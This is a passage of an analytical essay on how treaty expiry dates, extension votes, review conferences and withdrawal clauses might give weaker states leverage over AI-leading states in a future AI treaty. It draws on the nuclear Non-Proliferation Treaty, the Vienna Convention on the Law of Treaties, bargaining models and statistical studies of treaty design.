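# Review conferences, expiry dates and extension votes as leverage over AI-leading states

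## How treaties expire, renew, get reviewed and lose members

A treaty's duration and exit clauses set how long it runs, who decides whether it continues, and how a member may leave. They matter most in treaties between unequal parties, where one group promises something the other cannot directly force it to deliver. A treaty on advanced AI would probably be like this. The leading states, meaning those whose developers build the most capable systems (at present the United States and China), might promise to limit their own development, admit inspectors or share access. The weaker parties, members without comparable systems, would depend on the leading states to keep those promises. What could the weaker parties do if the leading states broke them?

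States seeking leverage over AI-leading states could threaten the treaty itself. Leverage here means the ability to get another party to do something it would not otherwise do, by credibly threatening to end an agreement, leave it or refuse to renew it. No binding global treaty limits frontier AI, so nobody has made such a threat under one, and any claim about how it would work is an inference from treaties on other subjects. The nearest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members once had the right to vote on the treaty's future, and in 1995 they gave up that right in return for a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process.

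### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, entered into force on 5 March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five keep their weapons, but they and all the other parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology.

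The two sides of this bargain are not equally precise. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), required the original non-nuclear members to start negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring them into effect within eighteen months of starting. Article VI, the disarmament article, has no timetable beyond "at an early date" and no inspectorate. It obliges states to negotiate, which they can do for decades without dismantling anything.

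The weaker parties also cannot tighten Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by themselves. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block a change to its own obligations. The weaker parties therefore have to look for leverage in the clauses on duration, review and exit.

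### Four instruments

A treaty with a **fixed term** ends on a set date, under a provision called a sunset clause. The NPT came close to having a fixed term. Article X.2 required a conference in 1995, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. The conference could not end the treaty immediately, but a majority that wanted it gone could have chosen one short final period. Article X.2 does not specify what would follow if no option won a majority.

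An **extension vote** is the parties' decision on whether, and for how long, a treaty continues past its term. Article X.2 also provided for this vote and required "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty". The majority was counted against the whole membership, so a state that stayed away or abstained in effect withheld its vote from every option. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto an amendment, but none could veto the extension decision, so the other parties could outvote them on how long the treaty would last. On 11 May 1995 the parties decided that the treaty should continue indefinitely, and Article X.2 provides for no second decision.

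A **review conference** is a periodic meeting that assesses how members carry out a treaty but does not decide whether the treaty continues. Article VIII.3 of the NPT required only one, in Geneva five years after entry into force. After that, a majority of the parties could call further conferences at five-year intervals. Their purpose is to review the treaty's operation "with a view to assuring" that members are realising its aims, but the article sets no penalty for a bad review.

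A **withdrawal clause** lets one party leave, usually after a notice period and sometimes only for stated reasons. Article X.1 of the NPT allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events in question. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause's wording to Article IV of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the 1963 agreement against nuclear tests above ground and under water. The NPT added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to give reasons. These requirements make leaving more public and more awkward, but the withdrawing state still decides for itself whether its interests are in danger.

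Extension votes, withdrawal and review conferences give states different kinds of power. An extension vote lets a majority end a treaty, or at least set a date for its end, and so change the legal position of states that voted the other way. Withdrawal changes the legal position only of the state that leaves. A review conference lets members put a state's failure on the record in front of other governments, but that state can carry on as before. The criticism may still embarrass a government into acting, but it is leverage in the strict sense only if it is backed by something else, such as a vote due at the same meeting or a member ready to withdraw.

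### What the law provides when the treaty does not

Many treaties have no clause on ending. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets the general rules for these. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice. The Convention does not apply to earlier treaties, so its rules apply to the NPT only as custom. The written rules would apply to an AI treaty signed now, for those members that belong to the Convention.

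Under Article 54, a treaty ends, or a party leaves, either as the treaty provides or by the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no terms on ending or leaving it, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties evidently meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice, four times the NPT's period. A weaker party that signed an AI treaty without an exit clause would therefore need to prove a right to leave, and the members could not end the treaty collectively without the consent of the leading states.

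Two smaller rules affect how a state might design a threat to withdraw. Under Article 44, a member must withdraw from the whole treaty or not at all, unless the treaty provides otherwise. It could not, for example, expel AI inspectors and keep its entitlement to shared models. Under Article 55, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because departures leave it with fewer members than it needed to enter into force. The NPT needed forty-three ratifications, but a walkout that left forty members would not in itself have released those forty, including the nuclear-weapon states, from their obligations.

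Article 62 allows a party to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to terminate or withdraw from a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach produced. Governments that negotiate a treaty because AI is advancing fast would struggle to argue later that they had not foreseen its advance, although a particular development, such as a cheap way round the treaty's limits, might qualify. This is an interpretation of the rule, which no tribunal has tested on AI.

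Broken promises come under Article 60, and here the weaker parties already have some legal power without any special clause. The article applies to a "material breach", which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. When one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach:

- all the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend the treaty or terminate it, either towards the defaulting state alone or among everyone;
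- a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state;
- any other party may suspend the treaty for itself, if the treaty is of a kind where one member's breach radically changes the position of every member.

Lawyers commonly cite disarmament treaties to illustrate the rule on radical change, and a treaty capping AI development would fit that rule fairly well, since each state accepts the cap because the others do. A promise to share access fits less well, and a country that lost the access it was owed would more naturally claim to be specially affected. Either way, an injured party acting alone can only suspend the treaty. Terminating it requires the agreement of every party except the defaulter, so in a treaty with two leading states, a single ally of the one at fault could block termination, as could the other leading state if it preferred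 to keep the treaty.

A material breach of a vague obligation is hard to prove. Under Article VI of the NPT, for example, a nuclear-weapon state that attends talks and blames the others for their failure has an arguable defence. A breach of a numerical limit on training runs, checked by inspectors, would be much easier to prove. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if, once it knows the facts, it agrees that the treaty remains in force or behaves as though it had agreed. Weaker parties that complain at review conferences for years but carry on as normal run some risk of losing that right. The rule does not affect a right of withdrawal written into the treaty.

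The procedure is slow as well. Under Article 65, the complaining state must notify the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, including the accused state, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, any party to the dispute can send it to a conciliation commission. The process could take more than a year, which is a long time in AI development. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so the drafters of an AI treaty could write a faster procedure.

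Under Article 70 of the Convention (FCDO, 1980), terminating a treaty releases every party from any further duty to perform it. If weaker parties ended an AI treaty because a leading state had exceeded its limits, they would free that state from the limits altogether. Suspension, covered by Article 72, is milder. It temporarily relieves states of their duties to each other, but they must meanwhile avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. Under Article 68, a state can also revoke a formal notice of termination, withdrawal or suspension at any time before it takes effect. A government can therefore use notice as a threat by giving it, bargaining before it takes effect, and then staying in the treaty.

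### AI diplomacy in late 2026

No AI treaty of this kind yet exists for these rules to apply to. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) agree closely, except that the US uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In remarks carried by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and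 competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel.

Trump then told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He was less absolute after the summit. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The two remarks are compatible if Trump objects mainly to rules that other countries help make. That would be bad for weaker parties, because it would allow an arrangement between the two leading states but not a treaty in which everyone has a vote.

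Bessent reported one substantive understanding from Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The US broadcaster VOA noted that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Vienna Convention covers written agreements between states, so it does not cover this one. The understanding has no term, and either side could drop it without notice.

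At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* also reports a proposal from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, to make companies accept the principles of a "Paris Call for AI Security" before they get access to markets. Macron's proposal is the closest thing to leverage in the current diplomacy, but it relies on withholding customers rather than on a treaty clause.

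The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as mines and incendiary weapons, had a review conference due in November 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) records that ministers at a New York forum wanted states to use the conference to open negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference gave campaigners a date and an audience, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few unwilling states can stop the rest. Goldberg was soon discussing a "recent setback" to the proposed treaty in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation.

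In the newest proposal, announced on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the United Kingdom would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology beneficial and away from bad actors. Burnham hopes for signatures at a summit in November 2027. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts the plan with Trump's dismissal of international guardrails. G20 leaders meet before that summit, in Miami on 14–15 December 2026. Trump has said that China will be represented there in some way, but not at what rank, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's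 *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* Burnham's announcement contains no clauses on duration or exit, unlike some AI treaties drafted by researchers outside government, and G20 declarations are not normally legally binding.

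## Bargaining theory: when an expiry date helps the weaker side

Whether an expiry date helps the weaker parties to a treaty depends on what each side would have if the treaty lapsed. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, calls the state that would lose less without a deal the more powerful one. By that measure, a country with no advanced AI of its own could be the stronger party in a negotiation if the leading state needed the treaty more.

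### How fallbacks decide who concedes

A simple example is a treaty between one leading state and a group of weaker states that vote together. While the treaty is in force, the leader gets benefits worth 100 and the group gets 40. If it lapses, the leader gets 60 and the group 30. Keeping the treaty is therefore worth 50 to the two sides together (140 less 90).

The usual prediction for such a case is John Nash's bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the two sides have equal bargaining skill and can compensate each other freely, they split the total gain equally. Each adds 25 to its fallback, so the leader ends with 85 and the group with 55. The leader had 100 before the vote, so it has to concede 15 to keep the treaty, perhaps by accepting tighter limits or sharing more access.

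An expiry date helps the group because the treaty lapses if talks on new terms fail. Without one, the treaty would continue with the same payoffs of 100 and 40, so the leader would have no reason to give anything up and the group would get nothing extra.

An expiry date can also hurt the group. Suppose the leader would get 95 without the treaty and the group only 10. The gain from renewal is now 35. Each side adds 17.5 to its fallback, so the leader ends with 112.5 and the group with 27.5. The group had 40, so this time it concedes 12.5 under the same clause.

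In this model the leader's concession equals half the difference between the two sides' losses from a lapse. In the first case the leader would lose 40 and the group 10, so the leader concedes 15. In the second the leader would lose 5 and the group 30, so the group concedes 12.5. A government deciding whether to ask for a sunset clause needs to estimate both losses, because a large loss for the leader doesn't help if the government's own loss is larger. Experience with investment treaties is discouraging for weaker states. Huikuri argues that economic power gives a state better alternatives and so a more credible threat to leave, while states that were weak when they signed remain constrained.

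### Keeping the promise after the vote

The leader usually has to deliver on its concessions after the group has voted. Suppose the leader loses 15 by delivering, and the group will end the treaty at the next vote if the leader has broken its promise. The leader would lose 40 if the treaty ended, but governments care less about distant losses. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a loss one year away counts for 90 per cent of the same loss today, and a loss two years away for 81 per cent. If the next vote is T years away, the threatened loss counts for 40 × 0.9^T today, and the leader keeps its promise only if that is at least 15.

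| Time to next vote | Leader's expected loss, discounted | Promise costing 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 23.6 | Kept |
| 10 years | 13.9 | Broken |
| 25 years | 2.9 | Broken |
| No further vote | 0 | Broken |

The longest term that works is a little over nine years, but this depends heavily on the discount factor. The limit falls to about four and a half years at 0.8 and rises to about nineteen at 0.95. The NPT's first term of twenty-five years would be too long at all three discount factors, and after the treaty's indefinite extension the nuclear-weapon states faced no further extension vote.

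A generous promise before a final vote is weak evidence of good faith. Fearon points out that if states expect no deal to be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and one of them might as well concede straight away without intending to keep the agreement.

The calculation treats the 40 as a single lump and ignores other reasons for keeping a promise, such as reputation or domestic law. It also assumes the weaker states can see whether the leader has kept its promise, and will certainly vote yes if it has and no if it hasn't. With a five-year term, the leader would keep its promise only if it thought breaking it raised the chance of lapse by at least about 64 percentage points.

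It also assumes that the leader must give up the 15 immediately. If the leader could choose when to act, it could wait until just before the vote and then give up 15 to avoid losing 40, even under a twenty-five-year term. A promise to provide something once, such as access to a model, would therefore need its own deadline. A cap on development is less vulnerable to this kind of delay because the leader has to observe it all the time.

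A state's preferences can also change with its government. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) models negotiations in which one government may lose office before the parties renegotiate. In the model, that prospect can either help the talks or wreck them, and it changes how the states divide the gains. A president with two years left might care very little about a vote five years away, in which case 0.9 is far too high.

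### Would the weaker states really vote no?

In the first example, the group gets 40 from the treaty even if the leader concedes nothing, but only 30 if the treaty lapses, so it would lose 10 by voting no. A leader that knows this can refuse to concede, or break its promise later, and expect the group to renew anyway. Nash's equal split assumes that both sides can hold out equally well, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

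The threat to vote no is more believable if the group would prefer a lapse to a treaty the leader ignores. This might happen if the weaker states had given up their own AI programmes, or opened their data centres to inspectors, in return for access that never came. A no vote could also make sense as a gamble on a better treaty. Suppose the treaty the leader ignores is worth 40 to the group, and a no vote would lead either to a treaty the leader honours, worth 55, or to a permanent lapse, worth 30. Leaving aside any losses from delay, the group should vote no if it thinks the chance of the better treaty is above 40 per cent.

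The leader may not know how much a lapse would hurt the group. Fearon analyses a version of his model in which each state knows its own cost of non-cooperation but knows only that the other's is between 1 and 2. States with lower costs hold out longer. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state with a cost of 1.5 would hold out for about four years and one with a cost of 1.2 for about eleven. Holding out convinces the other side because a state with higher costs would give in sooner. Weaker parties would therefore have to go without the treaty long enough to show the leader that they can withstand a lapse.

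The weaker states also have to act together. If the leader concedes, every weaker state benefits, including those that took no risk to win the concession, so each would prefer the others to do the threatening. This is a collective action problem, and a leading state can exploit it by dealing with governments one at a time. If a hundred weaker states would share the 15 equally, each would get 0.15. A leader that needed thirty of their votes could instead offer thirty states 0.2 each. Those thirty would do better than under the general concession, the other seventy would get nothing, and the leader would give up 6 instead of 15. It could offer aid, trade or a private arrangement for computing power, and threats might require it to give up even less.

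Before the 1995 NPT conference, South Africa proposed extending the treaty by successive twenty-five-year periods but, according to the Acronym Institute, failed to unite enough of its partners in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Under pressure from the United States and its allies, it then supported indefinite extension with added principles. The Western states also had to hold a coalition together. NonproArchive's *The NPT Extension Conference* (2023) lists keeping their non-aligned supporters from defecting and securing favourable voting procedures among their tasks.

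A government that holds out in talks among many states also risks exclusion, Fearon notes, because the others may make a deal without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain when negotiating the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on the European common market. The threat works best against states that the agreement can do without. An AI treaty could probably do without almost any one of its weaker members, but not without the United States or China.

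Secret ballots would help a little, because a leading state could not check whether it received the votes it had bargained for. But secrecy also protects members that desert the group, so its overall effect is uncertain. Delegates in 1995 argued over the question for most of the conference, and the Acronym Institute records that they adopted their rules of procedure only on 10 May, the day before the extension decision.

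### Red light, green light and consensus

The voting rule determines how many states a leading state has to win over and what it needs from them. Under what was called a "red light" rule in 1995, the treaty ends unless a majority votes to renew it, while under a "green light" rule it continues unless a majority votes to end it.

Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, writes that about 170 participants were expected in 1995 and that an option needed the support of at least 86 to win. Imagine an AI treaty with 170 members and the same majority, in which 50 states side with the leaders and 120 want the treaty to end. The leaders need 36 of those 120 to vote for renewal under the red light rule, but only 35 to abstain or stay away under the green light rule. Though the numbers are close, a government that has denounced a treaty in public will find it much easier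 to miss a vote than to support renewal.

| Rule | What keeps the treaty alive | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, majority | 86 votes to renew | Any 85 states can end it by withholding their votes |
| Green light, majority | Fewer than 86 votes to stop | Any 85 states can preserve it by withholding theirs |
| Red light, consensus | No objection to renewal | Any one state can end it |
| Green light, consensus | At least one objection to stopping | Any one state can preserve it |

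A consensus rule makes the default far more important. If the treaty ends unless everyone agrees to renew it, any member can end it by objecting. This gives the poorest member as much formal power as the United States or China, but it also lets a leading state escape its own limits. If the treaty instead continues unless everyone agrees to end it, a leading state, or any one friend of it, can keep the treaty going against the wishes of all the other members. The majority red light rule is the best of these rules for weaker parties that can stay united, since it lets a large group end the treaty without letting a single leading state do so.

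In 1995 the NPT required only a majority, but the parties felt they should decide by consensus if they could, as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains. Seeking consensus gives dissatisfied states bargaining power even when they lack the votes, though each also risks being blamed for a failure. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* describes a South African memo, written before the conference, that favoured extending the treaty through rolling fixed periods, each requiring a positive vote. This was in substance the red light rule.

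### Longer treaties and harder bargaining

Even if frequent votes help the weaker parties enforce promises, the shortest possible term may not be best for them. Fearon shows that a treaty's length affects both the negotiation of its terms and their enforcement, in opposite directions.

His model has two stages. Two states first choose between two deals, each of which both states prefer to no deal, but they disagree about which is better. Both hold out, at a cost, until one gives way, a contest that game theorists call a war of attrition. They then have to enforce the deal. Either state could gain for a while by cheating, but once the other detects the breach, cooperation ends for good. A state keeps its word if

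rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future, Δ the time it takes the other side to detect cheating, a the gain from cheating, c the cost of non-cooperation and z its share of the benefits. Patience and quick detection both make enforcement easier. A state with a small share is more tempted to cheat, but less so if it would suffer badly without the deal, which is why weak states put up with lopsided agreements.

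Patience has the opposite effect in the first stage. A state that cares about the distant future will fight harder over terms that it expects to live with for decades, and will mind the delay less. If D is the difference in value between the two deals, the expected wait in the equilibria with delay is at most

D / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)]

where c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of non-cooperation. In Fearon's example, D is 1, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, which gives an average wait of one year in the slowest case. Halving the discount rate would double the wait.

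Fearon extends the result to gains that last only for a limited time. States settle sooner when the gains will disappear sooner. Central bankers agree quickly on joint action to steady a currency, while Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands. By this reasoning, a five-year AI treaty should be easier to conclude than a permanent one. The inference is weaker if the parties expect to renew the treaty on the same terms, because they would then be bargaining over the long run.

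He also offers some evidence on deadlines from trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the key concessions came only just before Congress's grant of negotiating authority to the US government expired. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let such deadlines pass, perhaps partly because the law allowed a two-year extension. If members of an AI treaty could easily postpone a vote, they would probably make concessions late or not at all.

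A known end date can undermine cooperation from the start. If both sides know which round is the last, neither can punish cheating in it, so both cheat. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fearon attaches little importance to this problem because it disappears if, for example, the states are unsure when the last round will come. A sunset clause removes that uncertainty by writing the date into the treaty, but a good chance of renewal would still give the parties a reason to cooperate.

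Fearon's result on delay is also fragile. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, objects that the result disappears if the states can exchange offers instead of waiting for each other to give way. Fearon concedes that such models usually predict immediate agreement when each side knows the other's position, although long delays can return when the sides lack that knowledge. The theory gives a reason to expect hard bargaining over a permanent AI treaty, but it can't predict how hard the bargaining would be.

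### Learning who gains

States may also want a fixed term because they don't know how an agreement will turn out. Koremenos gives the example of two countries that invest equally in a joint research venture. They know it will yield $25 billion and expect to get half each, but they cannot tell whose industry will make better use of the technology. A finite agreement lets them find out and then adjust their investments, while an indefinite one would lock in the first division even if it proved badly wrong.

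In Koremenos's model, one party receives m + ε and the other g − (m + ε), where g is the total gain, m is the first party's expected share and ε is the error in that expectation. Neither party sees ε directly, because other events, such as a good harvest, also affect its results. Renegotiation is more valuable when ε could be large and less valuable when there is a lot of this noise, because the parties will have learned less about ε by the expiry date. She simulates a gain of 8, divided equally in expectation, with a possible error of 2 in either direction. When each error has a probability of 0.3, the states do better with one long agreement. As the probability rises towards 0.5, two short agreements become better.

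She applies this to the NPT, whose non-nuclear members did not know how seriously the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament or how much inspections would burden their industries. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Switzerland preferred a definite period, after which a conference would decide on renewal. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for each state that did not give six months' notice of leaving. The eventual compromise was the twenty-five-year term and the collective vote. Haftel and Thompson (2018) similarly argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that states reopen investment treaties after learning what their commitments entail.

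Koremenos assumes that bargaining power stays constant, so when the parties renegotiate after learning how the gains have fallen, they restore the division they originally expected. This compensates a state for bad luck but gives it no leverage to improve on its first bargain. The model also covers random errors in the division of gains, whereas a leader that breaks a promise has made a choice. In a footnote, she sketches a broader model in which the weaker states cannot observe the nuclear powers' efforts to disarm, only the resulting arms reductions, and decide on extension accordingly. This is closer to the problem of an AI treaty, but she does not develop it.

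Koremenos suggests that finite agreements linked by renegotiation may solve Fearon's dilemma. They lower the stakes of the first negotiation, while the prospect of later rounds still deters cheating. For this to work, the parties must think renewal likely. But an expiry date gives the weaker states leverage only if the leader fears that renewal will fail. Both conditions can hold only if the leader expects renewal if it keeps its commitments and expiry if it doesn't, so the weaker states would need to agree beforehand on what counts as keeping them.

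### What an expiry date costs

Koremenos reports that supporters of an unlimited NPT argued against a fixed term because states that knew when the treaty would end would feel pressure to acquire nuclear weapons by then. The supporters also wanted the treaty to last long enough for other disarmament measures to build on it.

The first objection holds in the fallback model even for a leader that wants renewal. If the leader raises its lapse value from 60 to 80, its concession falls from 15 to 5. It would therefore pay up to 10 for preparations it never expects to use, such as stockpiling chips for a large training run on the day after expiry. The weaker states could also prepare by building up their own computing capacity, but they would usually have less money for it.

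Short terms also discourage investments that take a long time to pay off. A project that costs 50 and returns 8 a year needs more than six years to recover its cost, so a government relying on access promised under a five-year treaty might not start it. If it does, it will depend more on the treaty at the next vote and have a worse fallback. The term that best enforces the leader's promises may be too short for the weaker parties to make much use of them.

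The most serious objection is that the leading AI states may be the ones that want an expiry date, if they expect to pull further ahead. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that a state that expects to grow stronger loses something by accepting a treaty that is hard to leave. Such a state will often ask for a sunset or withdrawal clause, or for a larger share of the benefits.

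The two sets of numbers at the start of this section could describe one treaty at successive votes. At the first vote, the leader would get 60 without the treaty and concedes 15. By the second vote, the leader has advanced and would get 95 without the treaty, while the group has become dependent and would get only 10. If bargaining still starts from the original terms of 100 and 40, the group now has to concede 12.5. A permanent treaty that the leader could not leave would have kept the group at 40.

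A leader in that position might not even want a quick settlement. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon cites the memo as an example of a state choosing to bear the costs of an arms race because it expects its rival to give way first. A leading AI state could likewise let a treaty lapse in the hope of better terms later.

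## Statistical studies of treaty duration and exit clauses

Koremenos examines a random sample of international agreements in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) and finds that the typical one has a finite duration. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements have a termination date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. The average agreement also has a withdrawal clause, so a government that asked for both in an AI treaty would be following normal practice. Researchers have mostly studied why states choose these clauses and how long states take to agree, so it is harder to find out whether weaker states have used the clauses to make stronger ones keep their promises.

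### The main sample

Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* uses 234 agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004, more than two-thirds of them between 1970 and 1999 (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). An earlier working paper with the same title as the book (Koremenos 2009) describes how she built a first version of the dataset, with 145 agreements. She took lists of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of registered treaties. She then put each list in random order and checked the agreements against a set of rules, one of which excluded agreements too vague to contain any objective test of performance.

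At least two trained coders then read each text independently and answered more than 500 questions about its design. On average they disagreed on about 4 per cent of the quantitative questions. Other coders judged what problems the states had been trying to solve, so that an agreement's clauses would not influence that judgement. The separation was incomplete because Koremenos helped judge the problems and also settled disagreements about the clauses.

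| Issue area | Agreements | Uncertain results | Incentive to cheat | Unequal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 71 | 80% | 29% | 29% |
| Environment | 25 | 48% | 20% | 8% |
| Human rights | 24 | 43% | 30% | 0% |
| Security | 25 | 68% | 24% | 32% |
| All | 145 | 66% | 27% | 21% |

About a third of the security agreements treated their members unequally, but usually only in procedures such as voting or monitoring. Only 2 per cent of the whole sample, or about three agreements, gave members unequal obligations, and only one of those was on security. The NPT imposes unequal obligations, and an AI treaty that put special duties on the leading states would too. Most of the sample is therefore a poor guide to either.

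Cheating was a serious problem in only about a quarter of the agreements. A cap on AI development would probably belong to that quarter, because each leading state could gain by secretly exceeding the cap while the other kept to it. Yet Koremenos finds formal punishment provisions in almost half of economic and human rights agreements but in a much smaller share of environmental and security ones. If an AI treaty followed the security pattern, its weaker parties would have no formal penalty to invoke and would depend more on the duration and exit clauses.

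### Why states choose a fixed term

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) reported the first large test of why states choose fixed terms, using a random sample of agreements from the same four issue areas. States were more likely to choose a finite duration when the results of cooperation were uncertain and when the states were more averse to risk. They were less likely to do so when a finite agreement was more burdensome for them.

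The coders could rate uncertainty as high only if they argued either that later events could substantially change how the parties shared the gains, or that nobody could be confident how the agreement would work in practice. A treaty on frontier AI would probably meet both tests. The result therefore suggests that governments would want a fixed term for an AI treaty, even if they had no thought of using the term as leverage.

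*Design in Context* (2014) argues that this kind of explanation leaves out the history between the parties. If states design agreements deliberately, the clauses that worked for them before should influence what they write next. This would matter less for the first AI treaty than for later ones, because its members would have no earlier AI treaty to copy. They would probably argue from their experience of nuclear and trade agreements, which differs greatly between governments.

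An expiry date often leads to another agreement on the same subject. Koremenos describes four short agreements on American farm exports that the United States and Taiwan concluded between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. She adds in a footnote that the United States could promise to continue such a relationship, or threaten to end it, to pursue its foreign policy aims in the country receiving aid. Here the expiry date gives leverage to the stronger party, because the recipient needs the next agreement more. A developing country that received access to advanced AI under a series of short agreements could be in the same position.

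The International Coffee Agreement is a more encouraging case for states that begin with a poor share. The 1962 agreement set export quotas, which also determined votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted quotas that could change. The parties settled the dispute by agreeing to a limited term with provision for renegotiation. They revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in the last. The renegotiations followed changes in production and bargaining strength. If the leading AI states kept pulling ahead, renegotiation would work against the weaker parties.

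### Duration, depth and survival

A treaty may last a long time because it requires little of its members. Koremenos compares the coffee agreements with the international convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. She suggests that the coffee agreements required the United States to depart further from its usual conduct, by supporting a price cartel, whereas many permanent human rights treaties are too vague to require much change. By this reasoning, a leading state's offer of a permanent AI treaty would not be evidence that it intended to restrain itself, since it might find a vague permanent promise easy to make.

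The same problem affects studies that use a treaty's survival to measure the strength of the commitment. Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar, compared US treaties with executive agreements, which presidents conclude without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. Using the official list of agreements in force for 1982–2012, he found that treaties stayed on the list longer and concluded that they were the more serious commitments. Koremenos objects that he did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Among the 76 agreements in her own sample with US participation, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain subjects and to have a finite term.

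Survival is an even worse measure of whether weaker parties got what they wanted. The NPT has been in force for more than fifty years, so it would score very highly, and its score would be the same whether the nuclear-weapon states had disarmed completely or not at all.

### How long negotiations take

Some statistical evidence supports the theory that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for longer. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compares the length of negotiations in a random sample of agreements from several issue areas. Agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. This supports Fearon's prediction, despite Koremenos's objection to his model. According to the paper, the trade-off for a quicker negotiation is that the agreement may not last as long.

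The NPT fits the pattern, since states were still negotiating its duration clause six years after talks began, as Koremenos notes in the conclusion to *The Continent of International Law*. But a single long negotiation is weak evidence, because the parties also had to settle inspections, disarmament and many other issues.

States choose a treaty's duration, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the difference in bargaining time the clause caused. Governments often want disarmament treaties to be permanent, and these are hard to negotiate anyway, while a routine sale of surplus grain is easy to negotiate and naturally has a short term. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't rule it out. The sample also omits talks that collapsed. If talks on permanent treaties collapse more often, the finding understates how much insisting on permanence hinders negotiations.

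The result makes it reasonable to expect that a fixed term would speed up the first negotiation of an AI treaty, though the factor of two is an average across very different subjects. The result is not evidence that the weaker parties would get better terms, since a short negotiation could mean either that both sides compromised early or that the weaker side gave in.

### What makes states reopen a treaty

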